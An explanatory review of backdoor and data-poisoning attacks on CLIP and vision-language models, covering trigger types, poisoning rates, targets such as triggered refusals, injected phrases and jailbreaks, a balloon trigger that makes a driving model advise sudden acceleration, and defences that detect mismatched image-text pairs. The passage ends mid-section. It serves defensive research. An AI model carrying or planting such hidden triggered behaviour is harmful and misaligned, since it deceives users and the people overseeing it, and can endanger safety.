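# Backdoor attacks on multimodal models, and defences that look for mismatched image-text pairs

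## How a backdoor gets into an image-text model

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model works normally on ordinary inputs. When an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, the model gives an output the attacker chose in advance, called the target. A trigger can be as simple as a small checkered square in the corner of a photograph, and the target can be a class such as "cat", a phrase, or a way of behaving.

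Image-text models are vulnerable to backdoor attacks because they learn from enormous collections of images with accompanying text. Much of this material comes from the open web, and nobody reads most of it. An attacker who adds altered pairs to such a collection can teach the model a false association. Many defences therefore start by searching the data for pairs whose text does not match the image. The way training uses each pair explains why this search often works and why it can fail.

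### Embeddings and contrastive training

Much of the research concerns CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced at OpenAI. CLIP has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding: a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The two encoders share one space, so it is possible to compare a photograph directly with a sentence. The usual comparison is cosine similarity,

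$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which depends only on the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the short arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) it comes to 24/25, or 0.96.

Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained on them in batches of 32,768. A batch of $N$ pairs contains $N$ real pairings of image and text and $N^2-N$ wrong ones. Training pushes the similarity of the real pairings up and that of the wrong pairings down, hence the name contrastive training. For image $I_j$ with caption $T_j$, the quantity to minimise (the loss) is

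$$\ell_j=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(I_j,T_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(I_j,T_k)/\tau)}.$$

The full loss averages this over the batch, together with a corresponding term that compares each caption with all the images. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and let training adjust it; *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that it was 0.01 at the end of CLIP's pretraining.

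At a temperature of 0.01, small differences in similarity have a large effect. Take an image whose similarity to three captions is 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. Dividing by the temperature gives 30, 25 and 20, and after exponentiation the first caption has 99.3% of the total. If the first caption came with the image, the loss is about 0.007 and there is almost nothing to correct. If the second caption came with the image, its share is only 0.7%, the loss is about 5, and training will change the encoders to raise that share. A caption counts as correct if the dataset pairs it with the image, whether or not it is true.

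After training, CLIP can sort images into classes it wasn't specifically trained to recognise. The user writes one caption per class ("a photo of a cat", "a photo of a deer"), embeds the captions, and picks the class whose caption embedding is most similar to the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, and most experiments on CLIP backdoors use it to measure success.

### One poisoned pair in training

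*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the standard attack with a picture of a deer captioned "A deer with a white background". The attacker adds a small patch to the image and replaces the caption with "An image of cat". The attacker then makes more of these poisoned pairs from other images, each with the same patch and a caption about cats. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered.

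Suppose the deer picture is in a batch that also contains a real caption about a deer. A model that has already learned something about animals might give the picture a similarity of 0.28 to the deer caption and 0.18 to its new cat caption. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss on the picture and its cat caption is then about 10, which is very high, and the next training step increases their similarity.

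One such pair would have little effect, because the model might link "cat" to anything in that photograph, including the white background. But the other poisoned images show trucks, kitchens and beaches, and all they have in common is the patch. The dataset also contains many normal deer photographs with deer captions, so linking deer to "cat" would raise the loss on those pairs. Ordinary cat photographs keep the embeddings of the cat captions roughly where they were. Linking the patch to "cat" raises the loss on few other pairs, because the patch hardly occurs elsewhere. The model learns this link because it is the easiest way to lower the loss.

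Poisoning changes how the model embeds images that contain the trigger. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) compared the embeddings of 500 photographs with and without a trigger, measuring distance as 2 − 2 × cosine similarity. The average distance between the two versions was 0.4 in a clean model and 1.62 in a poisoned one, equivalent to cosine similarities of 0.80 and 0.19. In the poisoned model, the images with the trigger also formed a separate cluster. When the trigger was added to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard test collection with 1,000 classes, the poisoned model classified about 99% of them as "banana", the attacker's chosen class.

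Swapping the caption also creates a mismatch in the data. The caption says "cat", but the picture still shows a deer because the small patch hides very little of the animal. A person would notice at once, and a clean CLIP model will usually give the pair a low similarity. A mismatched poison is a poisoned pair whose text does not describe its image or, where the text answers a question about the image, answers it incorrectly. An agreement check is any test that flags training data because its text and image do not fit each other, so it can detect pairs made by swapping captions.

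An attacker can also plant a backdoor without swapping captions. In one experiment, Bansal and colleagues added the trigger only to images whose captions already mentioned a banana, and left the captions unchanged. The attack worked on 83.58% of triggered test images, compared with 99.94% for a patch with swapped captions. Pairs like these are consistent poisons, meaning that the text fits the image or at least appears to. The banana experiment is also a clean-label attack, which changes only the images. "Consistent" is the broader term because it also covers rewritten captions that fit their images.

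### How few pairs it takes

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) introduced the caption swap against CLIP. Carlini and Terzis added poisoned pairs to Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images, and trained CLIP models on it from scratch. The trigger was a 16-by-16-pixel checkerboard patch on 224-by-224-pixel images, covering about half a percent of the area. With 300 poisoned pairs, a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the backdoor worked about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. Accuracy on clean images did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Carlini and Terzis report that earlier clean-label attacks poisoned an average of 1% of the training data.

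The paper also reports a smaller number for targeted poisoning, which readers sometimes mistake for a backdoor result. Targeted poisoning uses no trigger, and the attacker only wants one particular image misclassified. Three poisoned pairs in 3 million (0.0001%) achieved this in 40% of trials, and 15 pairs in a larger set of 15 million did so in 20%.

Another of their measurements helps explain why the backdoor takes hold at such low rates. Two unrelated photographs typically had a similarity of 0.1 in their model, but 0.78 once both carried the patch. The patch gave even a photograph of a deer and one of a truck very similar embeddings.

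Carlini and Terzis also kept the number of poisoned pairs fixed and varied the size of the dataset. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about as strong in 3 million examples as in 50,000. With 75, it held up until the dataset reached about a million examples and then weakened. (They judged strength here by how closely triggered images cluster, which takes far fewer training runs than measuring success directly.) This suggests that the number of poisoned pairs matters at least as much as their share of the dataset, so enlarging the dataset does not necessarily weaken the backdoor. It is less certain how far this extends, since their largest dataset had 15 million pairs and CLIP's own had 400 million. Bansal and colleagues backdoored a CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs, but they did so by fine-tuning it afterwards on poisoned data. Carlini and Terzis also found that larger models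 were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor, while one with 30 million always did.

*Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, a recent survey (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026), describes Carlini and Terzis's attack as able to leave the captions unchanged. In the original paper, however, every poisoned image gets a caption about the target, so the poisoned image-text pairs are mismatched.

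### Models that answer in text

CLIP only compares images with text, whereas a vision-language model takes an image and some text and generates a reply. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, whose design is typical. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a set of features, a small projection layer converts those into the same format as word embeddings, and a large language model takes them along with the question and generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

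Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first trained the projection layer alone, on 595,000 captioned images, with the captions recast as answers to a request for a brief description. Then they fine-tuned the projection layer and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning questions about images, and left the image encoder as it was. For an answer with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_L$ the loss is

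$$-\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i \mid \text{image},\ \text{question},\ x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

The training loss covers only the answer, so training makes the given answer more probable for the given image and question. The model is not trained to predict the question or to push mismatched image-text pairs apart.

A poisoned example is much like its CLIP counterpart. The picture shows two dogs and a small patch, the question is how many dogs there are, and the answer is the attacker's text, perhaps a refusal to reply, instead of "Two". At first the model might give the first token of that refusal a probability of one in a thousand, which adds about 6.9 to the loss. Other examples with two dogs and no patch still have "Two" as their answer, so the patch again predicts the change.

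In the usual attacks, these answers are mismatched too. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests defences against six attacks, four of which replace the original answer entirely with the target text. *BYORn*, another defence paper, is based on the observation that poisoned answers are often implausible given the image and the question. However, the mismatch is less clear than with captions. One of the attack goals in *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoors in vision-language models, is to have the model answer correctly and then add a sentence chosen by the attacker, so most of the answer still fits the image.

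*BackdoorVLM* also shows that poisoning rates do not carry over from one kind of model to another. With a small patch as trigger, a refusal as target and a poisoning rate of about 1%, the backdoor failed completely in LLaVA-1.5 and worked 5.2% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL. At 5% it worked 99.3% of the time in LLaVA-1.5, with the image encoder frozen in both cases. Triggers in the text of the question mostly succeeded even at 1%. The fine-tuning set had only about 20,000 clean examples, so 1% is about 200 examples and 5% is about 1,000. Those counts are fairly close to the 300 pairs that half worked on CLIP, although the rates are far higher than the 0.01% of Carlini and Terzis.

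### Contributed data and released models

Everything so far assumes an attacker who can only add data. Yang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, describe an attacker who posts poisoned samples on social media, where a model's owner is likely to collect them. The attacker in *CBV* (2026) publishes a whole poisoned dataset in a public repository and waits for people to download it. *Backdoor Cleaning Without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-Tuning* covers companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, where the customer who uploads the data may be the attacker. In all these cases the attacker has no control over the training, and whoever runs it has the poisoned data and can screen it.

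A different attacker trains the model and gives it away. Users receive the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, but usually never see the training data, so they cannot run an agreement check on it. This attacker is also more capable, because a provider can change the loss as well as the data, and *BackdoorVLM* treats such "training-level" attacks separately for that reason. Users can still test how the model behaves or try to remove a backdoor they suspect, but screening the data they later fine-tune it on cannot show that the model is clean, because the backdoor was there first.

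### Measuring an attack and a detector

Clean accuracy, one of two figures that describe how well an attack worked, is a model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. A model that classifies 590 of 1,000 ordinary test images correctly has a clean accuracy of 59%. This figure is a poor indicator of whether a model has a backdoor. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, a model trained on clean data scored 59.69% on ImageNet, and models with one of nine backdoors averaged 58.90%.

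Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that produce the target. If one adds the patch to 1,000 images of things other than cats and the model calls 800 of them cats, the rate is 80%. Bansal and colleagues leave out images that already belong to the target class, because a correct answer would count as a successful attack. The nine attacks in Chen and colleagues' tests averaged 80.37% with no defence, but one reached only 17.79%, so stopping that attack is weak evidence that a defence works.

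The figure also needs a baseline, because it can mislead badly when the target is a behaviour the model sometimes shows anyway. In *BackdoorVLM*, LLaVA-1.5 complied with harmful requests 32.3% of the time when attacked with the small patch at a 1% poisoning rate, but the original model had complied 35.6% of the time with no trigger.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of poisoned pairs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean pairs that it flags by mistake. If 10 of 1,000 pairs are poisoned, a detector that flags 9 of them and 99 of the 990 clean pairs has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. Even so, only 9 of the 108 flagged pairs, about one in twelve, are poisoned.

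This is worse in real datasets because poisoned pairs are so rare. Chen and colleagues report that, on Conceptual Captions with a poisoning rate of 0.5%, their own detector wrongly flags 5.79% of clean pairs on average when set to catch every poisoned pair. In 3 million pairs, that would mean 15,000 poisoned pairs among roughly 188,000 flagged ones. At Carlini and Terzis's poisoning rate of 0.01%, the same false positive rate would flag some 174,000 clean pairs alongside 300 poisoned ones. Discarding every flagged pair may be acceptable when data is plentiful, but having people check them all by hand is less practical.

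Both rates depend on the threshold for flagging a pair, but AUROC does not. It is the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose two poisoned pairs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean pairs score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The poisoned pair scores higher in five of the six possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

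A detector with a high AUROC can still miss a few poisoned pairs that look ordinary. Against a small-patch attack, Chen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.9964 for a detector that scores how similar caption and image are, but it had to flag 34.11% of the clean data to catch every poisoned pair. Missing just 1% of 15,000 poisoned pairs would leave 150, and Bansal and colleagues warn that 75 poisoned pairs in 3 million can be enough for a backdoor.

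## The range of triggers and poisoned pairs

The small patch is the simplest trigger in the published attacks. Researchers have also used faint stripes, warped images, single words, red balloons and questions that contradict their pictures. A defence can stop one of these triggers and miss another, so testing it only on patches gives little evidence that it works on the rest. Attacks also differ in what they make the model do and in whether the poisoned text fits its image. A defender can't infer one of these properties from another. For example, a trigger that nobody would notice may come with a plainly false caption.

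### Triggers in the image

A patch trigger covers a small area of the image with a fixed pattern. Researchers usually call the standard version BadNets, after the attack on image classifiers that introduced it. Most alternatives change the whole image slightly. A blended trigger is a second picture laid faintly over the first. A periodic-signal trigger (SIG) adds regular waves of light and dark. A warp (WaNet) bends the image a little without adding anything to it. A reflection (ReFool) makes a photograph look as if it was taken through a window.

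Sample-specific noise (SSBA) hides a different faint pattern in every image, so a search for a single repeated pattern finds nothing. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) points out that such varied triggers break the assumption that a backdoor has one universal trigger.

Liang and colleagues planted most of these triggers in CLIP and tested them on ImageNet. In *MTAttack*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) tried several of them on two vision-language models, aiming to make the model mention a target concept in its caption. The table gives their attack success rates without any defence, beside those from *BackdoorVLM* for attacks that aim to make the model refuse, at a poisoning rate of about 1%.

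| Trigger | CLIP, Liang and colleagues | MiniGPT-v2, Wang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, Wang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, *BackdoorVLM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 97.0% | – | – | 0.0% |
| Blended picture | 99.6% | 98.0% | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Periodic signal | 89.5% | 78.8% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Warp | 98.4% | 83.9% | 3.3% | – |
| Reflection | – | 89.2% | 97.9% | – |
| Sample-specific noise | 50.3% | – | – | – |

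Only the blended picture works in every experiment. Warps succeed on CLIP and MiniGPT-v2 but almost never on LLaVA-1.5. The periodic signal works very well on LLaVA-1.5 in one paper and fails completely in another. The two experiments had different targets and training data, and neither shows which difference mattered. *BackdoorVLM* suggests that vision-language models learn large changes to an image more easily than small ones. Its maps of the image encoder's attention fit this idea. Attention concentrates sharply on a patch but spreads over a blended trigger, so part of the blended pattern may be enough to activate the backdoor.

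Results for the plain patch conflict too. In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) put a white square in the corner of training images for four vision-language models, with one poisoned example for every 20 clean ones. The attack worked less than 3% of the time on all four, including LLaVA-1.5, where *BackdoorVLM* reached 99.3% at a similar poisoning rate. The difference may be due to the number of poisoned examples, which was 250 for Zhong and colleagues and about 1,000 for *BackdoorVLM*. That would fit Carlini and Terzis's finding that the count matters at least as much as the share. The training method is a less likely cause, because Zhong and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and *BackdoorVLM* reports 99.5% with LoRA as well.

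The same attack on the same model can succeed at very different rates on different datasets. When Zhong and colleagues placed the square at random, the attack worked on Qwen2-VL-7B about 80% of the time with one question-answering dataset and less than 2% of the time with another. A success rate without the defence is therefore a fair baseline only if it comes from the same model and the same data.

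A model can also carry several backdoors at once. Wang and colleagues planted four triggers in a single round of fine-tuning, each with its own target. Each trigger produced its target 98% to 99% of the time, so a defender who finds one trigger and trains it away can't assume the model is clean. When the four triggers were reflections, LLaVA-1.5 gave the intended target on about 51% of triggered COCO images and one of the other three targets on another 47%. A test that looks only for the intended target would count that 47% as failed attacks.

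### Triggers in the text, or in both

The trigger for a vision-language model can be in the user's question, with the image left unchanged. *BackdoorVLM* includes three attacks that insert words or a sentence into the text. At a poisoning rate of about 1%, they worked at least 97% of the time on both models for four of the five kinds of target. Zhong and colleagues had a success rate of almost 100% with a special word or a single Chinese character. A change of style is a less reliable trigger. Questions rewritten to sound like the Bible succeeded 60% to 86% of the time.

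Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021), in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, offer an explanation for the difference between text and images. A trigger word reaches the model as the same token every time, but an image first passes through a separate feature-extraction network that may distort or ignore a small patch.

The attack by Walmer and colleagues needs one trigger in the question and another in the image. In their main example, the model answers "wallet" only if the question begins with "consider" and the image has a small patch in the middle. With the most effective patch and 1% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor worked on 98.3% of inputs that had both triggers. The word alone set it off 1.1% of the time and the patch alone less than 0.3%. With plain coloured patches, the model relied mostly on the word, which activated the backdoor by itself on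 almost 30% of questions. They see secrecy as the main advantage of two triggers, because a user is very unlikely to use both by accident.

The poisoned data for this attack come in three equal parts. One part has both triggers and the false answer. The other two have one trigger each and keep their correct answers, which teaches the model that one trigger is not enough. An agreement check can therefore find at most a third of the altered examples. Those are the ones that matter, because the rest don't contain the false answer and can't plant the backdoor on their own. But if an evaluation counts all altered examples as poisoned, even a perfect agreement check would have a true positive rate of only 33%. Detection rates for this attack are therefore comparable only if the evaluations count the same examples as poisoned.

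Newer models seem to learn the two halves of a two-part trigger less evenly. *BackdoorVLM* tested four attacks of this type. When the target was a refusal, an added sentence or a jailbreak, the text half alone worked about as well as both halves together, and the image half alone almost never worked. The combination added much only when the target depended more on the picture. For instance, when Walmer and colleagues' attack was used on LLaVA-1.5 to swap one concept for another, it succeeded 22.6% of the time with the text alone, 9.7% with the image alone and 36.4% with both. A defender who tries only suspicious words would still expose most of these backdoors.

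Walmer and colleagues assume that the attacker supplies a finished model. They released 840 clean and backdoored models for research on defences, and tried to distinguish the two groups using the weights in the final layer. Their best simple classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.61, depending on the type of trigger, which is little better than guessing.

### What the trigger makes the model do

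*BackdoorVLM* sorts targets into five kinds:

- **Targeted refusal:** the model gives a fixed refusal instead of an answer.
- **Malicious injection:** it answers normally and then adds text from the attacker, such as an advertisement.
- **Jailbreak:** it complies with harmful requests that it should refuse.
- **Concept substitution:** it names the wrong thing in an otherwise fluent answer.
- **Perceptual hijack:** it answers as if every triggered image were one particular picture of the attacker's choice.

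An agreement check will find some of these attacks much more easily than others. Perceptual hijack gives the clearest mismatch, because the whole answer describes another picture. Concept substitution may put just one false word into a correct caption, and malicious injection leaves the correct answer in place. A refusal contains no claim about the image to check, although the same refusal repeated across hundreds of harmless questions is suspicious in itself. A jailbreak answer may describe the image accurately and do exactly what the question asks, but it is harmful, so a safety filter is a more suitable check.

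The benchmark covers twelve attacks. Three use text triggers, five use image triggers (a patch, a blended picture, a periodic signal, ImgTrojan and Shadowcast), and four use both. ImgTrojan replaces the whole image with a trigger picture. The next table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5 with the image encoder frozen. The first three columns are for a poisoning rate of about 1%.

| Target | Trigger word | Blended picture | Patch | Patch at 5% |
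|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | 100.0% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Malicious injection | 100.0% | 93.5% | 0.0% | 95.5% |
| Jailbreak | 99.7% | 95.4% | 32.3% | 97.1% |
| Concept substitution | 73.0% | 70.2% | 17.1% | 64.8% |
| Perceptual hijack | 98.4% | 93.8% | 0.6% | 59.5% |

Qwen2.5-VL was about as vulnerable to trigger words as the other model but more resistant to attacks using blended pictures, which succeeded 29.9% to 72.2% of the time. Shadowcast failed on both models, but *BackdoorVLM* used it to swap unrelated concepts, and Shadowcast was designed to swap similar ones.

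Concept substitution was the hardest target for nearly every attack, and it also occurred without the trigger. After training with the patch at 1%, LLaVA-1.5 made the false substitution on 17.1% of triggered inputs and 11.2% of inputs with no trigger, whereas the original model never made it. Ordinary testing, which usually misses a well-learned backdoor, can therefore reveal one that the model has learned badly.

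The effect of fine-tuning only one part of LLaVA-1.5 depended on the backdoor's target. With the patch at 5%, the refusal backdoor worked more than 99% of the time whether only the image encoder or only the language model was trainable. Perceptual hijack worked 85.6% of the time when only the image encoder was trainable and 45.7% when only the language model was. Concept substitution showed the opposite pattern, working 41.4% of the time with only the encoder trainable and 64.0% with only the language model trainable. Freezing either part can weaken some backdoors, but it does not reliably prevent them.

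Scores on ordinary questions were slightly lower after fine-tuning than in the original model, falling from 76.7 to about 75.2 for LLaVA-1.5. The drop was almost the same under every attack, including those that failed, so it probably comes from the fine-tuning itself rather than the backdoors. *BackdoorVLM* measures only attacks and does not yet support the detection of poisoned data.

### Fixed phrases in accurate captions

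Some attacks aim only to add text to the model's output. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents one called VLOOD. When an image contains a small patch, the model inserts a fixed phrase, such as "bad model with backdoor injection", into an otherwise accurate caption or answer. On the Flickr8k caption dataset, this phrase appeared for 99.9% of images with the patch and for none without it. The captions also stayed good, scoring 110.7 with the patch and 115.0 without it on CIDEr, a measure of how closely a caption matches human-written ones.

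The earlier attack *TrojVLM* (2024) has the same kind of target. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), an overview that presents both attacks, describes VLOOD as designed for attackers who have no access to the model's original training data. In both attacks the attacker trains the model and hands it over, so the victim has no poisoned pairs to screen.

Malicious injection in *BackdoorVLM* has much the same effect using only poisoned data, so a screener may well encounter such pairs. Most of the text still fits the picture, so a score for the whole caption will probably fall less than if the caption had been completely replaced. Repetition is likely to be a better clue, since the same odd phrase rarely appears word for word in clean captions for hundreds of unrelated images.

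### Printed and photographed triggers

Most of these experiments are digital, meaning that a program writes the trigger into the image file in the same form as during training. A camera reproduces the trigger less exactly. Liang and colleagues printed the triggers of six attacks as stickers and put them on household objects such as fruit, dishes and food packets. They photographed the objects with two phones, varying the angle, distance and lighting, and some stickers were bent or partly covered. They showed the photographs to models that they had trained on digital triggers only.

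| Attack | Digital trigger | Photographed sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain patch (BadNets) | 97.00% | 17.86% |
| TrojVQA (the two-part attack of Walmer and colleagues) | 98.25% | 16.00% |
| BadEncoder | 88.97% | 0.00% |
| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 0.00% |
| VL-Trojan | 2.69% | 0.00% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 65.03% |

BadCLIP++, the paper's own attack, uses a pattern that resembles a QR code and was the only attack to keep most of its effectiveness in the photographs. The figures need some caution because, according to the discussion of the photographs, BadCLIP worked from some viewpoints, but the table lists 0% for it. The models also classified the photographed objects correctly about 75% of the time, against about 59% for ImageNet, so the two tests differed in more than the use of a camera.

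The drop for the plain patch is still very large. A high digital success rate overstates the danger from a printed patch if a model receives images only from its own camera, but the digital rate is the relevant one if users can upload files.

### Natural triggers

A natural trigger is something that could be in the input anyway, such as an object in the scene or a common word. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) used a traffic cone, a balloon, a football, a rose and a fire hydrant as triggers. Their attack, BadVLMDriver, targets vision-language models that advise a self-driving car. When the trigger object is in view, the model recommends sudden braking or acceleration.

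Ni and colleagues first tested road images edited to include the objects. Success rates ranged from 58% to 90% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 57% to 79% for MiniGPT-4. At most 3.7% of images without the object led to the dangerous advice. They then tested LLaVA-1.5 on 100 real photographs of people holding a red balloon, and 92 made it recommend sudden acceleration. Real balloons worked about as well as edited ones (89.5%), unlike the printed stickers. The attack failed more often in cluttered scenes, such as one with many bicycles.

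*BackdoorVLM* lists BadVLMDriver among the attacks that need only poisoned data. Ni and colleagues, however, assume that the attacker trains the model and supplies it to the car maker, so in their scenario too the victim has no training data to inspect. The victim can still fine-tune the model further, and doing so on 3,000 clean road images brought the football trigger's success rate close to zero. But Ni and colleagues estimate that this takes almost as much effort as fine-tuning a clean model.

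Reflections could also serve as triggers, since windows and wet roads often produce them. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a reflection makes a driving model give a needlessly long answer, and the resulting delay is the harm. The word "natural" needs some care, because Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) note in *Natural Backdoor Datasets* that the original reflection attack on image classifiers produced its reflections by editing images, and that its effect in real scenes needed further study.

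Words can also be natural triggers. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop whose search engine returns one particular product whenever a customer's query contains "T-shirt". Customers activate the backdoor themselves, so the attacker never has to alter an input. Zhang and colleagues tested this attack, Text-Guided Backdoor, on visual question answering and on searches that combine a picture with a written request. The poisoned examples contain the trigger word and are labelled with the attacker's target. In this scenario, the attacker also has access to the fine-tuning, as a merchant training its own search model would.

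How well the attack works depends partly on how often the trigger word occurs in clean training examples. Zhang and colleagues also argue that an attacker may not want a high success rate, because a search engine that returned the same shirt every time would soon attract attention. Defenders therefore should not dismiss an odd pattern just because it is irregular.

Wenger and colleagues looked for triggers that already exist in datasets. Large collections such as ImageNet and Open Images contain many photographs of two or more objects together. Jeans, for example, often appear in pictures of guitars, motorcycles and horses. If an attacker gives all the pictures with jeans the same false label, without editing the images, a model trained on them learns jeans as a trigger.

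Wenger and colleagues tested this on ordinary image classifiers with ten classes and a poisoning rate of 20%, far above the rates in most work on CLIP. On Open Images, models with such backdoors predicted the target class for 68% of triggered images on average. Their clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% for models without a backdoor, a loss that a careful owner might notice. Wenger and colleagues left out triggers such as hands and eyes because these are so common in photographs that they would often activate the backdoor by accident.

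The term "natural backdoor" also has a second meaning. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, use it for weaknesses in models that nobody has poisoned. They found 315 of these weaknesses in 56 models from the internet, while scanners made for planted backdoors found at most 65. A pattern that reliably changes a model's output therefore does not by itself prove that anyone tampered with the training data. Screening the data also cannot remove a weakness that came from clean data.

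### A natural trigger can come with false text

An agreement check can catch a backdoor even when the trigger looks natural, because it tests whether the text fits the image and does not need to find the trigger. The label "umbrella" is as wrong for a photograph of a horse and a rider in jeans as it would be for the same photograph with a checkered patch in the corner.

| Attack | Trigger | Fit between text and image |
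|---|---|---|
| Caption swap of Carlini and Terzis | Added patch | Caption names something else |
| Clean-label attack of Bansal and colleagues | Added pattern | Caption is correct |
| Wenger and colleagues | Object already in the photograph | Label is false |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ordinary word | Label is the attacker's target, whatever the input |
| Ni and colleagues | Everyday object | Scene described correctly, advice false |
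| Lyu and colleagues | Added patch | Text is accurate apart from a fixed phrase |

The clean-label attack is the reverse of the jeans attack. A tool that searches for strange pixel patterns might find the added trigger, but an agreement check is unlikely to flag a picture of a banana with a caption about a banana, because the two match.

Existing defences failed in Wenger and colleagues' experiments, but none of the four tested compares a label with the content of its image, so the results don't show how well an agreement check would work. All four look for signs of a backdoor in the model's internal activity or its predictions. Three of them search for poisoned images. The best found 65% of these images, but removing them and retraining lowered the attack's success by only 4% on average. The other two found less than 10%.

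Such a check would still be difficult for photographs with several objects, because a label can seem to fit when the thing it names is somewhere in the background. Wenger and colleagues also warn that large public datasets have messy labels, so many of the mismatches in them will be honest mistakes.

The driving attack is a harder case. One of Ni and colleagues' examples of poisoned advice reads "Brake suddenly to keep a safe distance from the traffic cone." The image does contain a cone, and keeping a safe distance from it is sensible. This is still a mismatched poison by the definition used here, because sudden braking is the wrong answer to a question about the safe action. A check that only compares the words with what is visible would probably pass it, so a check would also have to judge whether the advised action is safe.

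### When the mismatch is the trigger

Zhong and colleagues' attack, BadSem, uses a contradiction between the question and the picture as its trigger, rather than a fixed word or pattern. If someone asks about a red curtain and the curtain is white, the model replies with the attacker's target word. It answers normally when asked about a red bus that is actually red, although that question also contains the word "red".

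Zhong and colleagues created the contradictions by changing either the question or the image. Each concerned a colour or an object, such as a cake in place of a pizza. With one poisoned example for every 20 clean ones, changed questions produced the target at least 99% of the time on all four models, and edited images did so 91% to 99% of the time. At one in 100, changed questions about objects still succeeded 89% to 96% of the time on the two models with published figures. These rates are somewhat inflated because they tried several contradictions for each example and counted a success if any of them worked.

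The models learned to respond to the contradiction between question and picture. When the two agreed about an object, the target output appeared in about 1% of answers or fewer. False activations were more common with colours, reaching 6.8% in LLaVA-1.5. In a model trained on edited images, changed questions also triggered the backdoor more than 98% of the time, which would be hard to explain if the model had only learned to recognise traces of editing.

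A training example of this kind has three parts to compare: the image, a question that contradicts it, and the attacker's word as the answer, which fits neither. A check that compares all three can detect either mismatch. One that compares only the question with the image would flag the poisoned examples, but it would also flag every honest mistake. Zhong and colleagues attribute such mistakes to children who call every tablet an iPad, colour-blind users, and blurred photographs in which a laptop looks like a tablet. Deleting every mismatched example would be a problem, because a model needs some of them to learn how to correct a mistaken question.

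Honest mistakes can also set off the backdoor once the model is in use. Zhong and colleagues tried two defences: further fine-tuning on 500 clean examples, and a standing instruction to avoid misleading questions. Both failed, and neither checks whether image and text agree. Fine-tuning may have failed because ordinary examples rarely contain a contradiction, so they do little to change how the model responds to one.

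### Image generators, speech and robots

Backdoors can also be planted in models that don't answer in text. Liang and colleagues cite work on backdoors that make diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, infringe copyright. These generators learn from captioned images, so comparing each caption with its image can also serve as a check on their training data. Ni and colleagues cite attacks on audio models. For speech, the corresponding check would compare a recording with its transcript. Wenger and colleagues describe an attack on lane detection in which the attackers poisoned the data with edited images, then activated the backdoor with real traffic cones. Liang and colleagues also cite an attack on embodied agents, which are AI systems that act through a robot or another body. When the output is a movement or a lane position, there may be no caption to compare with the image,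 so a check has to judge whether the action suits the scene.

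## Scoring how well a caption fits its image

The usual way to measure how well a caption fits its image is to embed both with a CLIP model that the attacker hasn't touched and compute their cosine similarity. A low similarity marks the pair as suspicious. This takes little computing. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) scored about 4,000 pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, 3 million pairs would take about half a day.

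### Relevance filtering

Yang and colleagues proposed this check as a defence against poisoned training data. They measured a caption's relevance by its cosine distance from the image (1 minus the cosine similarity) and removed every pair whose distance exceeded 0.80, which means a similarity below 0.20.

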